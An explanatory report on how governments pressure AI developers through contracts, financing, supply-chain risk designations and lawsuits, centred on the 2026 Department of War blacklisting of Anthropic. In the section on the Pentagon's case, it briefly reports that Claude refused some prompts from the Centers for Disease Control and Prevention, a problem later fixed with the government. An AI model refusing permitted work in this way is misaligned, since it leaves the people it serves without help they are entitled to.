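# How governments put pressure on AI developers through banks, financing, contracts and lawsuits

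## What does an AI developer depend on that a government can reach?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government can constrain them through formal regulation, meaning binding general rules that a legislature or agency makes through a set procedure and enforces with stated penalties. It can also use informal pressure, meaning action that pushes one company to change its conduct without a general rule requiring the change. For example, a company may do what officials want after a ministry cancels its contract, an official telephones its bank, or a prosecutor opens an inquiry.

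Governments were putting pressure on companies through financing, contracts and lawsuits before AI, and much of the evidence about this comes from banks, law firms and Chinese technology companies. AI developers deserve separate treatment because they commit to enormous costs years before the matching income arrives. They therefore depend on outside funding, computers owned by others and a fairly small number of large customers, all of which a government can reach.

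### Spending first, earning later

A developer trains a frontier model by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, and it pays for this computing power ("compute") before it has a model to sell. Once the model is on the market, the developer also pays for the compute used each time a customer runs it, a cost known as inference.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually clear example of a developer that depends on outside money, because its finance chief, Krishna Rao, had to describe its finances to a court. In March 2026 the company sued the US government over its blacklisting by the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In a declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Rao stated that Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion in outside capital. It had spent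 over $10 billion on training and inference, and had earned over $5 billion since it began selling its products. It had also bought computing infrastructure through long-term financing, which is available only while those providing it believe that Anthropic will pay. Rao told the court that even developers with strong sales "cannot yet self-fund the required infrastructure".

Rao was asking a judge to stop the government, and so had good reason to stress how fragile the company was. But the fundraising figure matches Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), which counted more than 200 investors and found that half of the money had come in during the previous month. The revenue figure is harder to interpret because it adds up past sales, and the company's sales were growing very quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud*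 (2026) put Anthropic's run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year, at over $19 billion that same month, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's finances had changed by autumn, when it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and for the first time its operations brought in more cash than they used, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). It also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

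Anthropic's computing contracts limit its independence. Tully added up seven of them and got $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The November share sale brought in $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and later reports put it above $100 billion. On either figure, Anthropic's cash would cover only about half of what it cannot cancel, and future customers and investors have to supply the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, working from the same prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), counted $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion ever raised, and roughly $800 billion in commitments. On either count, Anthropic has not spent most of the money it raised, and it needs capital chiefly to back its commitments for the next several years.

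OpenAI depends on outsiders even more heavily. It spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), and its revenue was $13.07 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, meaning that it will spend that much more cash than it takes in (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). As recently as June, it had forecast $25 billion (龙, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, 2026). In February, OpenAI told investors that its compute would cost about $600 billion. By July, that estimate had risen to $856 billion, with a projected cash burn of $278 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

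Raising that money has become harder. Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that in early December OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. The large agencies have not rated its credit, so borrowing is expensive. It has also put off going public until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

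| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz) | $10 billion (The Straits Times) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million (Dina) | about $13.5 billion (Dina) |
| Latest reported cash and securities | $122 billion, October prospectus (Tully) | over $73 billion, end of March (龙) |
| Computing commitments | $630 billion (Tully) | $665 billion to 2030, as of end of 2025 (龙) |

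The money also comes from a few investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed around the end of March 2026, and $110 billion of it came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. An official who can delay the listing could therefore delay that payment, unless OpenAI reaches the milestone first.

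Customers are similarly concentrated. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of its revenue passed through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers, according to Nolan. Amazon and Microsoft also supply Anthropic with computing power. Amazon is therefore a sales channel and a supplier for one frontier developer and a leading investor in another. Companies that compete for federal contracts also have their own reasons to keep officials content. When the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a $10 billion cloud contract, Amazon and Oracle went to court over it, and the government annulled the deal in 2021, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *Anthropic’s Department of War lawsuit is even higher-stakes amid the AI boom*.

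An AI developer also depends on a clean legal record, though the value of one is harder to measure. Investors, lenders and large customers want to know about lawsuits and investigations before they sign, and a company selling shares has to disclose the serious ones. Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks, including its dispute with the Department of War. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its stance on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

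### Three routes to the company

The simplest way for a government to put pressure on an AI developer is directly, as its customer, lender or shareholder. It can cancel the contract, refuse the loan or use its shares without anyone else's cooperation. The damage is limited to the government's own business with the developer, unless others become afraid to deal with the company.

A government can also put pressure on a developer through an intermediary, which is any bank, investor, cloud provider, contractor or customer that passes the pressure on. Officials often do this by jawboning, which means urging or threatening a private party to do what the officials could not, or did not, order by law. The intermediary may have no quarrel with the developer, but it acts to protect its own licence, contract or merger approval. For example, Rao told the court of hearing from a major investor that the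 Department of War was contacting companies in the investor's portfolio to ask about their use of Claude. Such an inquiry contains no order, but according to Rao, the companies grew worried about whether they could keep using Claude.

The remaining route is legal process, in which an agency opens an investigation, demands documents, or sues. The agency is using real legal powers, often to look into a real violation, and in that case the word "pressure" may be unfair. Legal process works as informal pressure when officials use it to obtain a change that the law in question does not require, though it is hard to tell from outside when they are doing so. It can work even if they would lose at trial, because defending a case takes money and executives' time and leaves investors uncertain until it ends.

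Officials can combine these routes. Cancelling a contract also sends a signal to banks and contractors, and a lawsuit gives a nervous lender a defensible reason to delay financing.

### Why a vague threat can reach further than a precise order

If the government explicitly forbids contractors to use a certain model in military work, a contractor can remove it from that work and keep using it everywhere else. If the government only hints at a restriction, or announces one on social media that lawyers cannot reconcile with any statute, contractors cannot tell what is forbidden. Third parties then commonly over-comply, avoiding the targeted company more than the law requires because they are unsure or afraid.

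They need not be cowardly or confused to do so. Suppose a contractor earns an amount G from government work, would pay c to switch from one AI supplier to another, and sees a probability p that staying with the disfavoured supplier will cost it the government work. Switching is the cheaper course whenever

p × G > c.

If G is $500 million and c is $2 million, which are invented but plausible figures, the contractor should switch as soon as it puts the risk above 0.4%. A clear order brings p close to zero for every use it doesn't restrict. A vague order keeps p small but unknown, and even a small p is enough to make a firm with large government revenue switch. The inequality also suggests that the firms that over-comply most will be those that earn a lot from the government and can easily buy a rival's model.

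Rao also expected defence contractors and others that depend on the department for money to be the most likely to read the government's action broadly. Law firms had already sent clients alerts suggesting that they might do best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and one market analysis called the measure a "sanction". Rao's staff estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk if customers read the measure narrowly, and that the total loss would be several billion once they allowed for customers who read it broadly. These forecasts came from an interested party, but the gap between them is still informative because they assume the same government action and differ only in how customers read it.

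Rao also described a possible cycle in which investors pull back from a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that seems to be struggling for capital. If that cycle took hold, Rao argued, it would be "almost impossible to reverse". This can also work against officials, because a developer has less reason to give in if doing so will not bring the customers back.

### When a threat gives leverage

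A threat gives a government little leverage over an AI developer unless the developer depends on what is being threatened, cannot replace it quickly, and believes the government will carry out the threat.

A developer's dependence on a source of money or computing power is partly a matter of scale. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so it has shown it can absorb the loss of a government contract of about that size. Losing access to capital or data centres would be harder to absorb, given the commitments in the table.

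How quickly a developer can replace what it loses depends on what it has lost. A developer with more than 200 investors can lose several and carry on, but one that raised nine-tenths of a round from three companies would find it harder to lose one of them. Chips and data centres take longer to replace than money because someone has to build them. In every case, cash gives a developer more time to find a replacement, so the same threat to funding would have put more pressure on Anthropic in March 2026 than it would after the share sale in November, and it would probably put more pressure on OpenAI now.

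Whether a developer believes a threat depends on how much carrying it out would hurt the government. The US military had used Claude in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios, so dropping it would be disruptive. Anthropic might reasonably have guessed that officials were bluffing, but it would have been wrong. By mid-June the Department of War announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reported. That was the department's own count, published during the dispute, but if it is roughly right, the military needed only about three months to become much less dependent on the company it was punishing. Each contract it moved also made the next threat of this sort easier to carry out.

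### What officials have asked for

In the best-known case of a government using these tools against an AI company, the company was the one that wanted limits. The Pentagon and Anthropic quarreled over how the military may use AI, including how far it may go in autonomous killing. Anthropic maintains that it never objected to particular military operations.

Governments also press for tighter limits on AI models. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control, which restricts who abroad may receive a technology. An export control is a legal order, so it is closer to formal regulation than a phone call to a bank is, though one that covers a single company's models is hardly a general rule. Within about four months, the same administration had punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much and had moved to restrict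 them further itself.

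## What can a government do to an AI developer as its customer?

A government that buys AI models can, like any large customer, insist on different contract terms, cancel the contract, or buy from someone else next time. Unlike a private customer, it can also ban a company from government work, make its other suppliers stop doing business with it, and in some circumstances order it to sell to the government. Between the autumn of 2025 and March 2026, the US Department of War used or threatened most of these measures against Anthropic.

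### What any buyer can do

Software companies normally attach a usage policy to their products, and a big enough buyer can ask them to change it. This is a serious request for an AI developer because once a model is running on a government's own classified systems, the policy may be the developer's only control over how people use it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called Anthropic's policy for military users "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what these users asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Claude Gov, the military version of the model, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores.

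If a developer will not change its terms, the government can stop buying from it. US federal contracts generally include a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government end the contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for the work already done and the cost of winding down, but not for the profit the contractor expected to make on the rest. The government can also let a contract expire without renewing it. A company's right to compete for federal work does not entitle it to a contract.

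In the Anthropic litigation, the same court wrote in its March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude and look for a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

But Anthropic could easily absorb the loss. Its agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, at most about 0.5 per cent of its sales at the rate it had reached by March. An official who wants to change such a company's conduct has good reason to look for a measure that also affects its other customers.

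### Suspension and debarment

A suspension temporarily keeps a company out of new federal contracts, usually while the government investigates it. Debarment is a formal ban for a set period, generally no more than three years. Agencies use both mainly against contractors that have committed fraud or badly failed to perform. Other federal contractors also normally may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000, unless it is for an off-the-shelf commercial product.

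Because these bans can do so much damage, contractors are ordinarily entitled to a formal process in which the government gives notice, states its grounds, waits for an answer and then defends its decision. A company that openly refuses a term during a negotiation has committed none of the offences that usually lead to a ban, so an attempt to debar Anthropic would probably have been slow and might well have failed.

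### Supply-chain risk designation

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it lets agencies exclude those products from contracts. Two federal statutes allow such designations, and the department used both against Anthropic. Anthropic was the first American company the government had designated, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown.

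Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that foreign suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The statute, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, defines that risk as the possibility that "an adversary" could sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on it or impair it. These systems include those used for intelligence, those used to command forces and those built into weapons.

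The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, dates from 2018 and is broader. Under its definition, the danger can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and includes extracting data as well as sabotage. The statute covers nearly every kind of information technology, including cloud services and equipment with some computing built in.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
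| Who decides | The Secretary of War, or of the Army, Navy or Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Products covered | National security systems and technology bought for them | Nearly all information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Required | Required, but can come later in urgent cases |
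| What the agency can do | Exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts | The same, and also find that it is not a "responsible" source |
| End date | None | 31 December 2033 |

Under both statutes, the official must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The official must also tell Congress which milder measures the agency considered and why they were inadequate. This requirement was important in Anthropic's case because the department could have taken the milder step of cancelling the company's contract.

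Section 3252 gives a supplier very little protection. The secretary can exclude it without warning and withhold the reasons. If the secretary withholds them, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual way to contest a contract award, in court or before the government's own auditors. In December 2024, Congress weakened the internal checks by removing the requirement for a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. But the department's own regulations still required that assessment, and the district court later found that the department had violated those regulations.

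Section 4713 looks fairer to the supplier, which normally sees the basis for the recommendation and has 30 days to argue against it. The supplier can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. But an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and give notice afterwards. The department did this with Anthropic. In an April order reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court listed what counts as urgent among the "novel and difficult questions" in the case.

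Both statutes apply to individual purchases. An agency can exclude a supplier while choosing among bids, or tell a contractor not to use that supplier as a subcontractor, but neither provides for a general ban on doing business with a company. In April the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit asked the two sides whether the department had yet taken any such specific step against Anthropic.

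Contractors still have duties after a designation. A standard clause tied to the 2018 law requires them to check a federal website for new exclusion orders at least every three months. If they find they have used an excluded product on a contract, they have three business days to report it and ten to set out a plan to deal with it. The clause used with section 3252 is vaguer and requires contractors to "mitigate supply chain risk". Mayer Brown warned that a contractor could breach that duty by continuing to use Anthropic's products on covered work, even if no official had told it to stop. The firm added that neither clause prevents contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their defence work.

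### Ordering a company to sell

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. Unlike designation, which removes a supplier, the law can make an unwilling company keep supplying the government.

Officials have much less experience of using the Act to change what a product may do. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, a law firm's alert published days after the threat, that the Act would "theoretically" have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's own terms. But under the Commerce Department's rules for such orders, a supplier can normally refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. It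 is even less clear whether the Act would let officials make a developer retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests. No court had to decide these questions, because the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead of using the Act.

### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Palantir, a defence software contractor. The Department of Defense's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

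Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control. The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From early December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

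Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Testing could in principle settle that technical claim, and the company might drop the exception as models improve. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Promising to obey the law would not resolve this objection, because the complaint is that the law permits too much. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

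On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This turned the department's disagreement with Anthropic into a purchasing rule for all its AI suppliers. The rule also made it harder to quietly exempt Anthropic, since other suppliers could ask for the same exemption.

By then, both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against using AI for surveillance and repression, and gave The New York Times an interview on the subject in February. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work.

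Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

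The two threats contradict each other, because the government would have to treat Claude as essential to national defence to use the Act, and as too dangerous to keep to designate Anthropic. They made sense together as bargaining tactics, since either would have punished Anthropic for refusing, but the department could hardly have believed both claims about Claude. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

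### What the government did next

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Department of War and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

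A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company that does business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was a secondary boycott, a demand that third parties stop dealing with the targeted company. Neither man cited a statute.

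The paperwork came afterwards. Michael approved a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March, although he had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and the department's regulations assigned such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. He later said that his office had taken them over for AI after a reorganisation. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters the next day, one under each statute. The section 3252 letter gave it 30 days to appeal but left out the factual basis for the decision, which Anthropic learned only after it had sued.

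On the morning of 4 March, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The California court treated this email as evidence that the department did not believe its own warnings about Anthropic. The email is also consistent with officials using the designation to get a better deal, which would explain why they kept negotiating after imposing it.

Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic before the letters arrived. On the day of Trump's post, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it uses to offer AI to other agencies. A State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The day after the post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. In the following week, the Treasury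 stopped using Anthropic's products, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its access, and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

These agencies were following the president's social media post. Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to exclude Anthropic from work for other agencies, and the department's letter under section 4713 covered only its own purchases, according to Mayer Brown. The post therefore affected far more of the government than either designation, at least until the court suspended the measures on 26 March. The department's chief information officer told staff on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to apply the ban to contracts with the defence industry.

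### The Pentagon's case

The department's central argument is that Congress should set the legal limits on how the military fights, and commanders who answer to an elected president should choose what to do within those limits. On this view, a supplier that forbids lawful uses puts its own judgement above theirs. Hegseth described this as an attempt to seize "veto power" over military decisions.

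Michael made a practical version of the same argument in a sworn declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders indicated that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but if that is what its leaders proposed, a commander would understandably object to a company executive deciding in an emergency whether an operation could go ahead.

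The department also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Its lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Officials cited two incidents: an Anthropic executive had asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation, and Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Neither is strong evidence of hostility. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the refusals do show that a developer's training choices can affect a government user even when no one intends sabotage.

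The department's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a war, but it abandoned this claim within weeks. The California court accepted Anthropic's unrebutted evidence that the company cannot access a model once it is on the department's systems. Anthropic can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the department tests before use. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but they conceded that its technology was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model. They said Anthropic was different because the government had lost trust in it.

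All this is a good argument for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for designation. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that a government that distrusts a model can stop doing business with its maker. Swingle replied that the department had to act quickly. The department's better answer is that cancelling its own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to it. That problem is real, but Michael did not mention it in the memo, and the California court thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with it.

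The California court struck down the section 3252 designation in August. But in September the appeals court upheld the exclusion under section 4713, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

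### What Hegseth announced and what the law allowed

Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced any company that sells to the military to choose between the military and Anthropic. A caterer with an army contract, for example, could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers described the measures much more narrowly when they defended them in court in March. The California court recorded several of their answers, and the law firm Wiley listed others in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

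| What a military contractor might do | Under Hegseth's post | According to government lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Use Claude in its own business | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Use Claude on work for another federal agency | Forbidden | Allowed, as far as the department's measures went |
| Write software for a national security system with Claude, under a general licence | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the department separately told it not to |
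| Hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on a national security system | Forbidden | Forbidden |

By the summer, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott, and its lawyers did not defend it. They argued instead that the court should not read the post literally, because Hegseth could not have meant to do something he had no power to do.

Contractors could not safely have made that assumption in early March. Mortlock and colleagues warned on 2 March that officials could enforce the boycott informally, even though it appeared to exceed the statute. Hegseth chooses whom the department hires, so the department could stop giving contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic, and a company that lost a bid would struggle to prove why. Hegseth had not withdrawn the post by late August. When the court asked in March whether the government would agree to an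 order blocking the boycott, its lawyer refused and said that the department would "take action as needed". Even after the government had explained how little it could legally forbid, a cautious contractor still had some reason to avoid Anthropic.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand, because the January order applied to every AI contract and the department had made each of them an award of up to $200 million in 2025. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised the company's concerns. This suggests that Google and xAI accepted the lawful-use term without seeking Anthropic's two exceptions, but Hegseth was bargaining and had good reason to make Anthropic believe it was the only company objecting.

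OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Those terms appeared close to what Anthropic had asked for, but Amodei disagreed. In an internal memo that The Information published on 4 March, he called the "safety layer" in the deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it.

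Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his view deserves somewhat less weight, but the two companies' terms could differ a good deal while covering the same subjects. A clause that repeats existing law adds no new restriction, because the department has to obey the law anyway. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed the use, and the department refused to accept such limits from any supplier. A technical safety layer could restrain the military more effectively than Anthropic's clause, which Anthropic had no way of enforcing, but only if OpenAI decides what the layer blocks.

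## What did the blacklisting do to Anthropic's business?

Losing its contract with the Department of War would not have hurt Anthropic much. The company was more worried about customers and investors who had read the posts of 27 February and wondered whether it was still safe to deal with Anthropic. It lost some of their business in March 2026 because of the blacklisting. The loss over the whole year is much harder to estimate, because Anthropic's sales more than tripled in the following months and nobody can know how fast they would have grown without the blacklisting.

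### How Anthropic arrived at its forecasts

Rao's forecasts depended on how customers would interpret the government's announcements. The lower forecast, a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue, assumed that customers would stop using Claude only in their work for the department. Customers might instead conclude that any business with Anthropic would endanger their contracts with US agencies. Rao estimated that, in that case, revenue from defence contractors and other customers that depend on the department's money could fall by 50 to 100 per cent.

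The higher forecast, of several billion dollars across the whole business, sounds like a worst case. But according to the declaration, as The Times of India reproduced it, Rao had already adjusted the figure for how likely each customer was to take the wider reading. The calculation therefore had roughly this form:

expected loss = the sum, over all customers, of R × q × d

Here R is what Anthropic expected to earn from a customer in 2026, q is the probability that the customer takes the wider reading, and d is the share of its spending the customer would then cut.

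The answer depends heavily on q. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic expected $20 billion from its customers in 2026, and that customers who took the wider reading would cut their spending by three-quarters. Anthropic would lose $3 billion if those customers accounted for a fifth of its expected revenue, but $750 million if they accounted for a twentieth. Anthropic sued ten days after the posts, so its staff had very little time to find out what customers were thinking, and they had no earlier case to learn from. Rao swore to the declaration, which is a good reason to trust its statements about past events but a weaker reason to trust its forecasts, since an honest forecast can still be badly wrong.

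The US District Court for the Northern District of California repeated these estimates in its August ruling, but only as Anthropic's fears of what would happen if the designation and the business restrictions stood in full. The same court had suspended the measures challenged there on 26 March, so the forecast was never tested.

### What customers did in the first weeks

More than 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing what a company declaration called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Some customers went further than voicing concern. Anthropic's lawyer Michael Mongan gave Judge Rita Lin several examples at a hearing on 10 March, the day after the company sued, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. The August ruling cited another example, taken from a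 declaration.

| Customer | What it did | Money involved | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services company | Paused negotiations | $50 million contract | Mongan, in court |
| Financial technology company | Halved its contract | From $10 million to $5 million | Mongan, in court |
| Pharmaceutical company | Asked to shorten its contract by 10 months | Not stated | Mongan, in court |
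| Partner serving the Food and Drug Administration | Switched to a rival model for that work | Its contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year | Company declaration |

None of these customers was obviously covered by the law the department had used. Drug makers and financial firms do not usually build national security systems, and the Food and Drug Administration is a civilian agency. These customers were either following the president's post or avoiding Anthropic out of caution. The link to the blacklisting is clearest for the financial technology company, which, according to Mongan, "explicitly tied" the reduction to Anthropic's trouble with the government. A pharmaceutical company might want a shorter contract for other reasons, such as the risk of committing to one supplier for a long time when AI models change quickly.

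The known amounts are small. If the $50 million deal never went through, losing it and half of the other contract would have cost Anthropic $55 million, about 0.3 per cent of its annual sales at its March rate. The pharmaceutical company and the Food and Drug Administration partner would add to that, but probably not enough to reach even the hundreds of millions in Rao's narrower forecast. A lawyer asking for urgent help would also have picked striking examples. But Mongan was speaking only eleven days after the posts, and large companies usually take longer than that to replace a supplier they have built into their software. Any list of lost business would also have left out customers that never opened negotiations.

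The court found it undisputed that defence contractors using Claude in government work had also begun to reassess their reliance on it, and that many were looking to end it. "Undisputed" means only that the government offered no evidence to the contrary, which is weaker support than an independent check. But in their own brief, trade associations for government contractors also reported that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. They said contractors had no clear guidance on what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce.

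Those costs fell on Anthropic's customers and do not appear in its accounts. Microsoft, which holds stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, also warned the judge that government suppliers would face significant costs to remove Anthropic's software, and that some might find no substitute. The expense of switching would have kept some suppliers with Anthropic for a while, but it would also have made them wary of building anything new on Claude.

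### The cycle that Rao feared

An investor told Rao that the Department of War had asked several companies in the investor's portfolio about their use of Claude. Rao heard this over the weekend after the posts, before Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic under any statute. If this second-hand account is accurate, officials were making these inquiries when the only published guidance was two social media posts.

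Even well-informed readers struggled to describe the rules. As an example of the confusion, Rao cited a Yahoo article that, in Rao's view, wrongly reported that Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to bar contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The article matched Hegseth's post almost exactly but described the law poorly, and a customer's purchasing department could easily have relied on it.

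Rao argued that investors might hesitate to invest even if they understood how limited the government's legal powers were. They put money into Anthropic because they expect its models to stay at or near the frontier. If they begin to doubt this, Anthropic has to pay more for capital and can afford less computing power than its rivals for research and for serving customers. Its next models are then weaker, which gives investors more reason to doubt. Losing customers can start the same process.

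A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the government's action directly costs a company L in revenue, and every dollar lost leads nervous investors and customers to take away another m dollars in the next round. As long as m is below 1, the total loss is

L + mL + m²L + … = L / (1 − m).

If m is 0.5, the cycle doubles the original loss, and if m is 0.9, the loss grows tenfold. At 1 or above, the losses continue until the company fails or something outside the cycle stops them. Rao's warning that the damage would be nearly irreversible implies that m could get close to 1 for a frontier developer. This is plausible for a company that must constantly raise money, but the loss also has to last long enough for investors to notice it. An early injunction, a new funding round or a popular new model could each interrupt the cycle.

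### What happened to sales and funding

Investors kept funding Anthropic after the blacklisting. In late May, three months after the posts, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to a news aggregator's summary, Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. That round brought in about as much as Anthropic had raised in total up to March. Its annualised revenue was $47 billion, according to the same summary, compared with roughly $14 billion in February.

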